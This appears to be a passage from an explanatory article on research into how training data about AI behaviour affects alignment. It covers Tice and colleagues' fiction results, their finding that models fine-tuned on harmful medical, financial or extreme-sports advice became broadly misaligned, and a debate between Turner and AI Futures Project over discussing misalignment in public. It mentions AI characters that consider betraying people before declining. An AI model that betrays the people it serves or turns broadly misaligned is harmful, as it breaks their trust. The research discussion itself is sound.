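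Results for fiction differ between studies. Tice and colleagues got poor results from general stories about virtuous AIs and much better ones from documents about specific high-stakes choices. They suspect that fiction devotes too many words to plot and scenery, or that their small models couldn't apply its lessons to unfamiliar situations. Their examples of good behavior also had to describe the danger, because the AI in them often considered betraying people before deciding not to. Such examples would be harder to write if people stopped discussing how AI might go wrong.

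When Tice and colleagues later trained their models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, all the models became broadly misaligned, even the one earlier trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

Turner thinks public discussion of misalignment does harm if the effect is strong and companies do nothing about it in training. AI Futures Project replies that if a superintelligence's behaviour depended on such details, we would already have failed. It compares the situation to being locked in a self-driving car that chooses its destination from everything humans have written, and begging people never to mention Death Valley. Companies are responsible for fixing the problem, and Anthropic has at least started. Getting everyone to keep quiet would be far harder and would mean silencing the safety researchers who discovered it.
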